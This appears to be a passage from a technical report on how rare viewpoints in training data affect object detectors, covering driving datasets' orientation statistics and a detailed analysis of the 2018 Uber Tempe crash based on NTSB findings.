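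| Object (correct COCO class) | Upright, all horizontal directions | Random orientations that Inception-v3 recognised | Random orientations that fooled Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shepherd (dog) | 89 | 93 | 30 |
| Tiger cat (cat) | 72 | 83 | 13 |
| Motor scooter (motorcycle) | 100 | 60 | 28 |
| Police van (car) | 100 | 83 | 4 |
| School bus (bus) | 100 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 13 objects | 94 | 81 | 24.5 |

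The last column exaggerates the effect of turning an object at random, because Alcorn and colleagues included only orientations that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. They had also selected objects that YOLOv3 recognised easily when upright, which raises the figures in the first column. The comparison still shows that a detector with a different design and training data often fails on the same orientations as a classifier.

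For road use, the first column is the most informative. YOLOv3 recognised the scooter, the van and the school bus from every horizontal direction that the team tried. It must therefore have learned enough from COCO to recognise such vehicles from the front and rear, either from examples of those views or by transfer from other views. It did worse on the dog and the cat. Its 89% on the German shepherd means that it got 32 of 36 images right. Each horizontal direction accounts for only three of the 36, one at each distance, so a detector could fail on every image from the most nearly head-on direction and still score 92%.

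The 30 objects did not include bicycles. The closest substitute is the motor scooter, which is probably easier to recognise head-on than a bicycle because it has a solid body and a wide front. Alcorn and colleagues checked only the labels, not how well the predicted boxes fitted the objects, so a correctly labelled head-on scooter would have counted as correct even in a profile-shaped box.

### One object from every side

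Alcorn and colleagues then trained AlexNet on both the original ImageNet photographs and the images it had misclassified. Its error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on new orientations of the same 30 objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. AlexNet had learned to recognise particular 3D models from unusual angles, and very little of this carried over to other 3D models in the same classes.

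This makes the number of images a poor measure of how well a dataset covers a view. A thousand head-on photographs of one bicycle might do little to help a detector recognize a different bicycle head-on. The test used tumbling objects and a classifier from 2012, so the effect could be weaker for upright bicycles and newer networks. The effect is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result that using fewer 3D models per class substantially lowered the score.

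None of these experiments measured how quickly accuracy recovers as missing views are added back. Peng and colleagues compared a full set of front views with none, and Madan and colleagues always left the missing combinations out entirely. Alcorn and colleagues did not know how many tilted objects their networks had trained on. To find out whether 20 head-on bicycles are enough or 2,000 are needed, someone would have to add head-on images of different bicycles in steps and measure accuracy on head-on bicycles separately at each step.

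### Random rotations and larger training sets

Deitke and colleagues used Alcorn and colleagues' design with many more objects and newer networks. They rendered about 47,000 3D objects from 1,156 classes in 12 random orientations each. The networks were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with text from the web. The best one classified 32.9% of the images correctly, and it classified 52.1% of the objects correctly in at least one of the 12 orientations.

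Deitke and colleagues use the second figure as a stand-in for accuracy on a normal view, and conclude that performance drops dramatically when objects appear at unusual angles. The stand-in is imperfect, because 12 attempts succeed more often than one even if orientation makes no difference. If each image had an independent 32.9% chance of success, the network would get at least one of the 12 right for over 99% of objects:

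1 − (1 − 0.329)¹² = 0.99

The actual figure of 52.1% means that the network failed to recognise almost half of the objects from any angle it was shown. Rotation may not be the cause of those failures, since the classes are numerous and finely divided, and some of the 3D models may look odd from every side. Among the objects it recognised at least once, the network was right in 63% of the images (32.9/52.1). The weakest network in the comparison was right in 49%. Random rotation thus appears to make CLIP lose between a third and a half of its correct answers on objects it can recognise.

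The comparison also included two versions of CLIP with the same architecture, one trained on about 400 million images and the other on about 2 billion. Five times as much data raised accuracy on random orientations only from 30.6% to 32.9%, and the share of correct images among recognised objects only from 61% to 63%. If photographs from the web mostly show objects upright and from familiar sides, adding more of them leaves other orientations rare.

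### From classifiers to road detectors

Some classifier errors would not matter for driving. ImageNet has separate classes for police vans, minivans and ambulances, so confusing them counts as an error. Alcorn and colleagues accepted "car" as a correct answer from YOLOv3 for a police van. A driving system mostly needs such broad classes, so in this respect the classifier results overstate the danger.

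In other respects, classification is easier than detection. Alcorn et al. and Deitke et al. showed classifiers a single object on a plain background, and Zhao et al. cropped their photographs around the object. A detector can also miss an object altogether, whereas a classifier always assigns some label. Detectors should therefore show an effect in the same direction, but the percentages should differ.

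The percentages also describe how particular older networks behaved. AlexNet dates from 2012, YOLOv3 from 2018 and the CLIP comparison from 2022. A team that uses a newer detector needs to run the test on its own model.

There is less evidence for dogs than for bicycles. Zhao and colleagues used only rigid classes, and the objects in Madan and colleagues' main experiments were vehicles or handwritten digits. Peng and colleagues included horses, but their mAP figures average the results for horses with those for 11 other classes. Alcorn and colleagues tested a German shepherd and a tiger cat, but these were 3D models rotated in a fixed posture. A real dog facing the car may also be sitting, running or sniffing the ground, and each posture changes how it looks from the front. A detector would have to handle an unfamiliar viewpoint and an unfamiliar posture at once, and none of these experiments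 varied both.

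## Which views are rare in driving datasets?

Driving datasets contain few side views of cars. A search found no similar counts of views for cyclists or dogs, although several datasets record the angles needed to make them.

Most analyses of driving datasets don't count how often each view of an object appears. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz compared KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, Lyft Level 5, ONCE and Audi's A2D2. They measured the labelled objects' distance, box size and position in the image, but not which way the objects faced. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) compares Argoverse 2 and five other datasets by distance and number of objects per frame. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares six datasets by lighting, weather and number of cities.

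A car travelling at 100 km/h has to detect an oncoming cyclist from about twice as far away as one riding in the same direction, so training data needs front views of cyclists at greater distances than rear views. Diviš and colleagues calculated that a car braking at 7 m/s², with no reaction delay, needs about 93 m to stop from 130 km/h and 55 m from 100 km/h. Four of the six datasets had no labelled pedestrian more than 93 m away, while nuScenes had 6 such pedestrians and Lyft Level 5 had 55. The calculation assumes a stationary obstacle. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers another 20 m while the car brakes from 100 km/h, so the detector would have to find that cyclist from the front at about 75 m. For a cyclist riding the same way as the car, about 37 m is enough, because the car only has to slow down to 5 m/s.

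### How the recording car shapes the data

A car with a front camera mostly records the rears of vehicles ahead of it and the fronts of oncoming ones. Suppose another vehicle points along the road, in either direction. The angle from which the camera sees it then differs from a pure front or rear view by

arctan(sideways distance / distance ahead)

For a car parallel to the camera's direction and 3 m to one side, the viewing angle, measured from a direct front or rear view, is 6° when the car is 30 m ahead, 17° at 10 m and 45° at 3 m. This is also the angle between the car and the centre of the camera's view, so a front camera that covers 25° on each side can never show such a car more than 25° from a front or rear view. A vehicle appears side-on in that camera only if it is crossing or turning.

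Sideways-facing cameras also record cars in the next lane and at the kerb. Diviš and colleagues report that Waymo used five cameras, nuScenes six and ONCE seven, but they analysed only the front cameras because they were interested in adaptive cruise control. A developer who uses only the front cameras discards many of the dataset's side views.

Relative speed also affects how often each view appears. At 50 km/h, the recording car gains about 9 m/s on a cyclist riding the same way at 5 m/s, and closes on an oncoming cyclist of the same speed at about 19 m/s. Between 60 m and 10 m away, a camera taking ten images a second records the cyclist seen from behind about 56 times and the oncoming one about 26 times. A car driving ahead at the same speed as the recording car may stay in view for minutes and add hundreds of nearly identical rear views to the dataset.

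*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) limited repetition by keeping one frame every four seconds from 53 hours of driving in 31 European cities. This removes most duplicates, but it can't add views from directions the car's cameras never recorded. Datasets made by filming objects individually don't have this restriction. For example, *Every9D-22M* (2026) takes 200 frames from each of its videos of everyday objects and reports coverage from all viewing directions.

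### Cars by direction

The clearest count comes from KITTI, a 2012 dataset recorded in a mid-size German city. *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data* (2013) sorted the cars in KITTI's tracking videos into eight ranges of azimuth. Front and rear views dominated, and the part used for training had only 16 examples of cars facing right. The paper attributes this imbalance to the camera being mounted on a moving car. Together, the videos contain 27,300 car boxes but only 579 car tracks, about 47 boxes per track, so those 16 examples could all show the same car.

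The shortage was worse within individual body types. None of the seven types, which included hatchbacks and minibuses, appeared from all eight directions in the training set. For sedans and convertibles, the test set included directions that were missing from the training set. Scoring each direction separately during testing would reveal those gaps.

Waymo Open, a dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo released in 2019, shows a similar pattern. *3D Data Augmentation for Driving Scenes on Camera* (Tong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plots the headings of vehicles in Waymo Open's training set and calls the distribution extremely imbalanced. Most headings were close to 0° or 180°, meaning the vehicle pointed the same way as the recording car or the opposite way. Headings around 45° were the rarest. Heading differs from azimuth, since a parked car with a heading of 0° appears side-on as the recording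 car passes it, but the two are closely linked in images from the front camera, which Tong and colleagues used.

In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, car boxes also cluster at certain angles. *nuScenes* (2019) describes these as "vertical and horizontal" and attributes the pattern to parked cars and cars in the same lane. If "horizontal" means at right angles to the recording car, nuScenes may have more crossing vehicles than Waymo's front camera recorded, and diagonal headings would be rare. The search found no counts by direction for Argoverse 2 or ONCE.

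### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians appear from the side much more often than cars do. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) used recorded body angles to classify 194,909 pedestrians in a version of the EuroCity data, and found 38.6% front views, 31.3% side views and 30.1% rear views. Side views would make up 50% if people faced every direction equally often and the front, rear, left and right views each covered a quarter of the circle. They are underrepresented by that standard, but there are still about 61,000 of them. The comparison depends on where the paper drew the boundaries between views.

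Braun and colleagues give the number of people in several datasets. The KITTI figures are their estimates, because its test labels are private.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Riders | Orientation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | about 9,400 | about 3,300 | about 12,700 |
| CityPersons | 31,514 | 3,502 | none |
| Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist | 8,919 | 23,442 | none |
| EuroCity Persons | 218,505 | 19,780 | 211,295 |

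Riders here include people on bicycles, motorbikes and scooters. The search found no count of riders by the direction they face, even for KITTI and EuroCity Persons, which label rider orientation.

The number of riders in these datasets limits how well they can cover every combination of view and lighting. Only 1,564 of the EuroCity riders appear at night. About 60% of the dataset is for training, which leaves roughly 940 night riders to train on, or 117 for each of eight directions if they were spread evenly. Parallel Domain, a company that sells synthetic training data, used half of KITTI's labelled images for training and counted 734 cyclists in them, about 92 per direction. It found 1,168 cyclists in the 67,300 training images of nuImages, a camera dataset related to nuScenes. If the spread is as uneven as it is for cars, some directions have far fewer examples than these averages.

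Driving data largely lacks side views of cars. Whether it also lacks side views of bicycles, and whether ordinary photographs lack front views of them, can't be determined from the counts. A cyclist riding along the road, like a car, appears mostly from behind or in front. But cyclists also cross at junctions, as pedestrians do, and parked bicycles stand at many angles. The share of side views for bicycles is therefore probably between those for cars and pedestrians.

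Front views of bicycles may be scarce in both the VOC photographs and driving data. The VOC photographs contained very few head-on bicycles. In driving data, an oncoming cyclist appears in about half as many frames as one riding the same way as the recording car. In countries that drive on the right, oncoming cyclists also tend to be on the far side of the road, where they look smaller and other vehicles can hide them. If so, driving data has plenty of rear views but may not have many front views.

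Collections of ordinary photographs don't all share VOC's bias. *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) measured azimuth in two collections of car photographs and one of aircraft, and found quite different distributions. A team pretraining on photographs to make up for views missing from its driving data needs to check which views those photographs contain.

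### Riders and pushed bicycles

Datasets differ in whether a rider and a bicycle share a box. *A Unified Framework for Concurrent Pedestrian and Cyclist Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses images from Beijing in which one box covers the whole cyclist and another covers only the person. In EuroCity Persons, riders and their vehicles are separate categories, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Under nuScenes's labelling instructions, annotators include the rider in the bicycle's box.

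This choice affects how much a missing view matters. A box shared by the rider and bicycle, or drawn around the bicycle alone, is much narrower from the front than from the side, while a box around the rider alone changes much less. The Beijing team used this by having their program look first for upper bodies, which look similar on pedestrians and cyclists. The program then proposed several boxes of different shapes around each upper body, and a neural network identified which ones contained a pedestrian or a cyclist.

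A person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe, usually counts as a pedestrian. The label definitions of Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset on which CityPersons builds, put someone pushing a bicycle in the "person" class rather than the "rider" class. In nuScenes, annotators don't include a pedestrian standing next to a bicycle in the bicycle's box. A person pushing a bicycle would therefore normally be labeled as a pedestrian and a bicycle without a rider, with nothing to link the two labels. KITTI and Waymo Open score detectors only on vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the pushed bicycle doesn't count in their results.

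The search found no count of pushed bicycles. To make one, someone would have to find pedestrian boxes that touch riderless bicycle boxes and then check the images, since many of those people will just be walking past a parked bicycle. Labelling errors would also complicate the count. For example, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* shows a EuroCity image in which the annotator labelled a scooter rider as a pedestrian and left out the scooter.

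### Dogs and CODA

Many driving datasets do not label dogs. Waymo Open, ONCE and KITTI have no animal class. nuScenes has a general class for animals, and Argoverse 2 has one for dogs. Both use 3D boxes with a heading, which record roughly which way an animal's body points. The boxes don't record whether the animal is sitting or lying down, or which way its head is turned.

If nuScenes contains very few animals, their number matters more than their heading. Half of the nuScenes classes together account for only 6.9% of its labels, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The nuScenes paper gives a ratio of 1 to 10,000 between the rarest and the most common class. With an average of 20 vehicles in each of 40,000 labelled frames, the most common class has at most 800,000 boxes, so the rarest has at most about 80. Animals may not be the rarest class, but even several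 hundred would provide few examples of each combination of species, direction and distance.

CODA, a collection of 1,500 unusual road scenes, labels dogs. Li and colleagues took most of its scenes from the ONCE dataset, using a program to find candidates. The program grouped lidar points into objects and removed background objects such as buildings. It then ran an ordinary detector on the camera image and removed every object the detector recognised. People checked the rest and kept 1,057 scenes out of about a million.

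CODA's filter would have kept an oncoming bicycle that the detector missed, so the dataset could in principle contain unfamiliar views of familiar objects. But fewer than 600 of its 5,937 objects belong to familiar classes. For the scenes from KITTI and nuScenes, Li and colleagues started from existing labels of uncommon objects, so an ordinary bicycle at an unusual angle had little chance of being selected. The best conventional detector reached 12.8% on CODA's main measure of recall. That figure mainly reflects classes missing from the detectors' training, so it would be a poor estimate of how often they miss a bicycle seen from the front.

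### KITTI's orientation score

KITTI's benchmark includes a score for how well a detector estimates which way objects face, called average orientation similarity (AOS). It works like the eleven-level AP but gives less credit for a correct box if the predicted angle is wrong. At each level of recall r, the similarity is

s(r) = (1/|D(r)|) Σ δ (1 + cos Δ)/2

D(r) is the set of boxes that the detector outputs at that recall, δ is 1 for a box that matches a real object and 0 for a false detection, and Δ is the error in the angle. A matching box scores 1 if its angle is exactly right, 0.5 if it is 90° off and 0 if it is 180° off. AOS combines the eleven recall levels the same way AP does.

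An object that the detector misses has no predicted angle, so it isn't included in the sum. It lowers AOS only by limiting the detector's maximum recall, as it does with AP.

Suppose 90% of the cars in a test set show their front or rear and 10% are side-on. One detector finds all the front and rear views with perfect angles, but no side-on cars. If it has no false alarms, its precision is 1.00 at ten of the eleven recall levels and zero at the last, so its average precision (AP) and average orientation similarity (AOS) are both 0.91. Another detector finds every car without false alarms but gets every angle wrong by 35°. Its AP is 1.00, and its AOS is also 0.91. Dividing AOS by AP measures only the accuracy of the angles on detected cars, so the first detector scores 1.00 even though it misses every side-on car.

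*Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data* used a similar score with a weight of (180° − Δ)/180°, where Δ is the angle error. Its basic detector, trained on KITTI cars, had an AP of 86.6% and a weighted score of 65.8%. The difference of about 21 points comes from errors in the estimated angles of cars the detector found. Readers can't tell from either figure whether the cars it missed were mostly side-on.

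### Detection results by direction

Tong and colleagues give separate scores for some of the less common vehicle headings in Waymo Open. They tested FCOS3D and SMOKE, two detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera image. The score is a form of AP that tolerates some error in distance and, like AOS, gives a detection less credit if its heading is wrong.

| Vehicle heading | FCOS3D | SMOKE |
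|---|---|---|
| All | 0.573 | 0.579 |
| Around 45° | 0.293 | 0.312 |
| Around 90° (side-on if straight ahead) | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| Around 135° | 0.223 | 0.264 |

On these headings, both detectors scored about half their overall score or less. This is consistent with rare views causing failures, but rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because both detectors did worse at 135° than at 45°, where training examples were rarest. Vehicles at these angles are often turning or crossing, when other traffic can hide them. The score also counts both missed vehicles and wrong headings. Wrong headings lowered FCOS3D's overall score by only about 0.01, but they may lower its score far more on vehicles that point in unusual directions.

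The search found no comparable results for cyclists. The Beijing researchers report that their detector found 92.5% of upper bodies in test images of moderate difficulty, but they don't report how this varied with the rider's direction. *On the safety of vulnerable road users by cyclist orientation detection* (2020) notes that work on detecting cyclists rarely considers orientation. It uses 20,229 cyclists in 11,103 images and treats eight directions as separate classes, an approach a team could use to measure recall for each direction.

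Detectors score lower on cyclists than on other road users, but overall scores don't show whether missing viewpoints are the cause. In Tong and colleagues' test on Waymo Open, which ignored errors in heading, FCOS3D scored 0.585 for vehicles, 0.339 for pedestrians and 0.231 for cyclists. Parallel Domain trained the older detector YOLOv3 on KITTI and measured an AP of 80% for cars and 35% for cyclists. Cyclists are smaller than cars and much less common in both datasets, which could explain most of the difference even if the training data showed them equally from every side.

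## Did missing training data cause the 2018 Tempe crash?

The investigators' record contains little evidence that a missing viewpoint in the training data caused the Tempe crash, although the crash is often used as an example of that problem. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and her bicycle was side-on, the view most common in ordinary photographs. The software repeatedly mislabeled her, perhaps partly because its training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles. But the investigators also documented design faults in how the software predicted her path and when it could brake. Correcting those faults might have prevented the crash even if the software had still mislabeled her.

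### The last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 72 km/h. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an ADS still under development, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. Herzberg was crossing from the left on foot, pushing a bicycle, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting.

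The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its timeline appears in the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in a technical supplement, the *Vehicle Automation Report*. "Other" is the software's label for an object it could not identify, and "static" means that it predicted the object would stay where it was.

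| Seconds before impact | Label (sensor) | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
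| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on her right. It had classified her as stationary, so it planned to move the car in the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³.

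The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. After the second had passed, the car still could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had lost some speed in the last few seconds, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

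According to the NTSB's final report, the system alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, a second after the suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead states that the alert came when the suppression began.

### How each new label erased her movement

The software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict where it would go. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history was the list of positions where the software had detected the object.

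When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software's first prediction after a change was usually that Herzberg would stay where she was. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", and did not consider them obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.

The entries at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds show the effect. The software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would stay still. A tenth of a second later the label was unchanged, so the software combined her very short tracking history with the goal it assigned to bicycles and predicted that she would ride along the left lane, next to the car. She had moved less than 20 cm sideways in that time, probably too little to outweigh the assumption that bicycles follow their lane.

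A longer history would have shown that she was crossing. The NTSB's measurements allow an estimate of her speed. She was about 3 m from the median's kerb 5.6 seconds before the impact, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, whose edge was about 6 m from that kerb. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.75 m/s. At that speed she would have reached the car's lane, 4.1 m further on, about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the software first recorded her as partly in the car's path.

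Between the first detection and 2.6 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian moved about 5 m sideways. If the software had kept her positions from that period and extended them in a straight line, it would have predicted, even without classifying her, that she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

A correct label could have failed for the same reason if it had come late. If the software had switched from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have discarded her tracking history again. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only from the speed it had measured since the label last changed.

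### The view of the bicycle

Video from the car shows Herzberg and the bicycle at right angles to the car at the moment of impact. If she walked straight across, the view was almost the same from the start. Two objects that move at steady speeds towards a collision see each other at a constant angle. With the car at 20 m/s and Herzberg at 1.75 m/s, that angle is

arctan(1.75 / 20) = 5°

so the bicycle would have stayed within about 5° of an exact side view. The car was leaving a gentle bend during the first 1.7 seconds, which changes the angle by no more than about 2°.

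A training set that showed bicycles only in profile would therefore have suited this situation well. A shortage of front views cannot explain why the software mislabelled Herzberg, though it would be dangerous with an oncoming cyclist.

A shortage of side views in the training data could in principle explain the crash, since side views of cars are rare in some driving datasets and side views of bicycles may be too. But the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and again at 1.2 seconds, so it could recognise the side-on bicycle at least some of the time.

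The log attributes the first label to radar and all the later ones to lidar. In the recordings from both forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, beginning with her shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. By then the software had classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. A gap in the camera images used for training is therefore unlikely to have caused those early labels. It can't be ruled out, because the software combined data from all three types of sensor to classify objects, and a network may detect faint detail that a person watching the video would miss.

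According to one passage of the final report, lidar, radar and camera detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact. But the report's timeline lists only radar at that moment, and lidar 0.4 seconds later. If a gap in the training data affected the object's labels before the last 2 seconds, the missing data was most likely lidar or radar data.

### A person pushing a bicycle

A shortage of training examples of people pushing bicycles is more plausible than a missing viewpoint. A person pushing a bicycle has the outline of a pedestrian beside a riderless bicycle. If Uber's training data contained many cyclists and pedestrians but very few people pushing bicycles, the classifier might have switched between labels when it had to classify one.

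The labels fit this explanation only partly. "Bicycle" is half right, and a classifier could well assign it to an object that resembles two familiar shapes. But it should also have assigned "pedestrian" some of the time, and Uber's software never did. Until 2.6 seconds before impact, the software alternated between "vehicle" and "other".

Distance may explain why the software labelled Herzberg "other" at first, since few lidar beams would have hit her when she was first detected at about 99 m. With beams 0.2° by 0.4° apart, a solid block the size of a side-on bicycle would return about 8 points at that distance, 30 at 52 m and 100 at 28 m. Uber's scanner may have had a different spacing, but the number of points would have risen at a similar rate. The software labelled her "other" again 1.5 seconds before the impact, when she was only about 28 m away. Too few points can hardly explain that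 error, which makes an unfamiliar combination of person and bicycle a more likely cause.

Neither the final report nor the automation report describes the data that Uber used to train its classifier. They don't mention how many people pushing bicycles it contained, or whether engineers had labelled any. According to IEEE Spectrum, the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents in the weeks before it adopted its findings, so a statement about training data may exist elsewhere in the docket. Without one, it is a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis that the training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles.

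The claim that Uber's training data showed pedestrians only on crosswalks is also absent from both reports. Uber probably had recordings of people crossing elsewhere. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its developers regularly reviewed stretches of camera video. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, cyclists and animals.

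A recording becomes a training example only if someone selects and labels it, and people push bicycles across roads much less often than they walk across without one. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted road users along this part of Mill Avenue for a day in June 2018. It found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, though the NTSB suspected that a nearby concert had raised the numbers. The published count has no separate figure for people pushing bicycles.

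### Crosswalks and the missing pedestrian label

Why did the software never label Herzberg a pedestrian? The NTSB's final report gives two explanations that don't agree.

The report's account of the recorded data says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. The automation report has nearly the same wording. Read literally, this means that the software could label an object a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum reported it that way.

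The final report's analysis says instead that the software could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing between junctions. It attributes the missing pedestrian label to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it calls a challenge for any automated driving system. On this account, the lack of a crosswalk affected only the predicted path.

The second explanation fits better with the rest of the record. According to both reports, the software gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their measured speed as long as it continued to classify them as pedestrians. This rule would have no purpose if the software could never classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The first explanation may have combined two failures, the wrong label and the wrong path, into one sentence with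 one cause.

If a rule restricted the pedestrian label to crosswalks, adding training examples would not have produced the right label on Mill Avenue, and Uber would have had to change the rule. If the classifier could label pedestrians anywhere, it failed on Herzberg for another reason, possibly a lack of similar training examples.

Both explanations could be partly true. If Uber's classifier used an object's position on the map as an input, and most of the labelled pedestrians were on pavements and crosswalks, it could have learned that an object in the middle of a traffic lane was probably something else. That would be a gap in the locations the training data covered. But there is no statement in either report that the classifier used map positions.

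Under any of these accounts, path prediction still had two faults, both from rules that Uber's engineers had chosen. The system did not assign jaywalkers a goal of crossing the road, and each time it changed Herzberg's label, it discarded the evidence of where she was going.

### Would the right path have been enough?

Suppose that the software had kept the wrong label but predicted the right path. Whether the car could have avoided Herzberg depends on how much distance it needed to stop. At 20 m/s and a constant deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

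20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 m

The car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. But Uber also limited how fast the deceleration could change, to 5 m/s³. The brakes therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum. During that time the car travels

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.7 m

and slows to 15.1 m/s. Stopping from there takes another 15.1² / 14 = 16.3 m. The total is 42 m, or 2.1 seconds of travel at the original speed. Almost a third of that distance is due to the limit on how quickly the braking could build up.

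The table compares this with the distance that remained. The NTSB gives the figure for 3.9 seconds, and the others follow from the speeds in its timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the point of impact | Distance needed to stop within Uber's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | 42 m |
| 2.6 | about 50 m | 42 m |
| 1.5 | about 28 m | 41 m |
| 1.2 | about 22 m | 40 m |

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could therefore have been enough for the car to stop in time, even with the label "bicycle". The software was supposed to change its plan whenever the predicted path of any object crossed the car's. Because the car could still stop within the limits, the software would not have treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking. However, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop fully, which left only 0.4 seconds for the software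 to decide and the brakes to respond.

The car may not have needed to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. She was walking out of its path and would have moved another 1.75 m across the road for each second the car was delayed.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limits. If it had started braking at once instead of suppressing braking for one second, the car would still have hit Herzberg, at about 56 km/h instead of 63 km/h. The suppression made less difference than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³ and removed the suppression. With both changes, braking from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 37 km/h.

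The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Police tests showed that the Volvo could decelerate at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. If the brakes had acted instantly, the car would have stopped in about 21 m at that rate, just within the 22 m that remained. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a collision was still likely, but at a much lower speed.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so the result doesn't show how often the revised software would have braked for no reason at 72 km/h.

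### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

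An attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer in the test car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. The investigators found that the street was much brighter than it looks in the car's video. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

That estimate looks cautious. The car was 74 m from the point of impact when it came out of the bend, and the NTSB calculated that the operator could have waited another 1.9 seconds before braking fully. That is close to the 3.9 seconds before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at constant speed in the same time. At 0.92 g it would need about 21 m to stop, which leaves 53 m, or about 2.7 seconds, for the operator to react.

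The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing, as contributing factors.

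In its findings, the NTSB treated misclassification of objects as expected in a system under development, and criticised Uber for failing to manage that risk. It did not try to establish why the classifier failed, so its statement of probable cause neither confirms nor rules out a gap in the training data.

Uber disabled one safeguard, Volvo's own collision avoidance system, whenever Uber's software was driving. The Volvo system could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake automatically. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

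Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and direction to produce 20 versions. The car slowed down enough for her to get out of its path in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it tested the braking more than the system's ability to recognise her.

A physical test gives better evidence about recognition. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. A production system from the same period could therefore respond to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across its path, at least on a test track. The result doesn't show whether the system had been trained on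 similar examples or was simply set to brake with less certainty about the object.

### Uber's simulation with newer software

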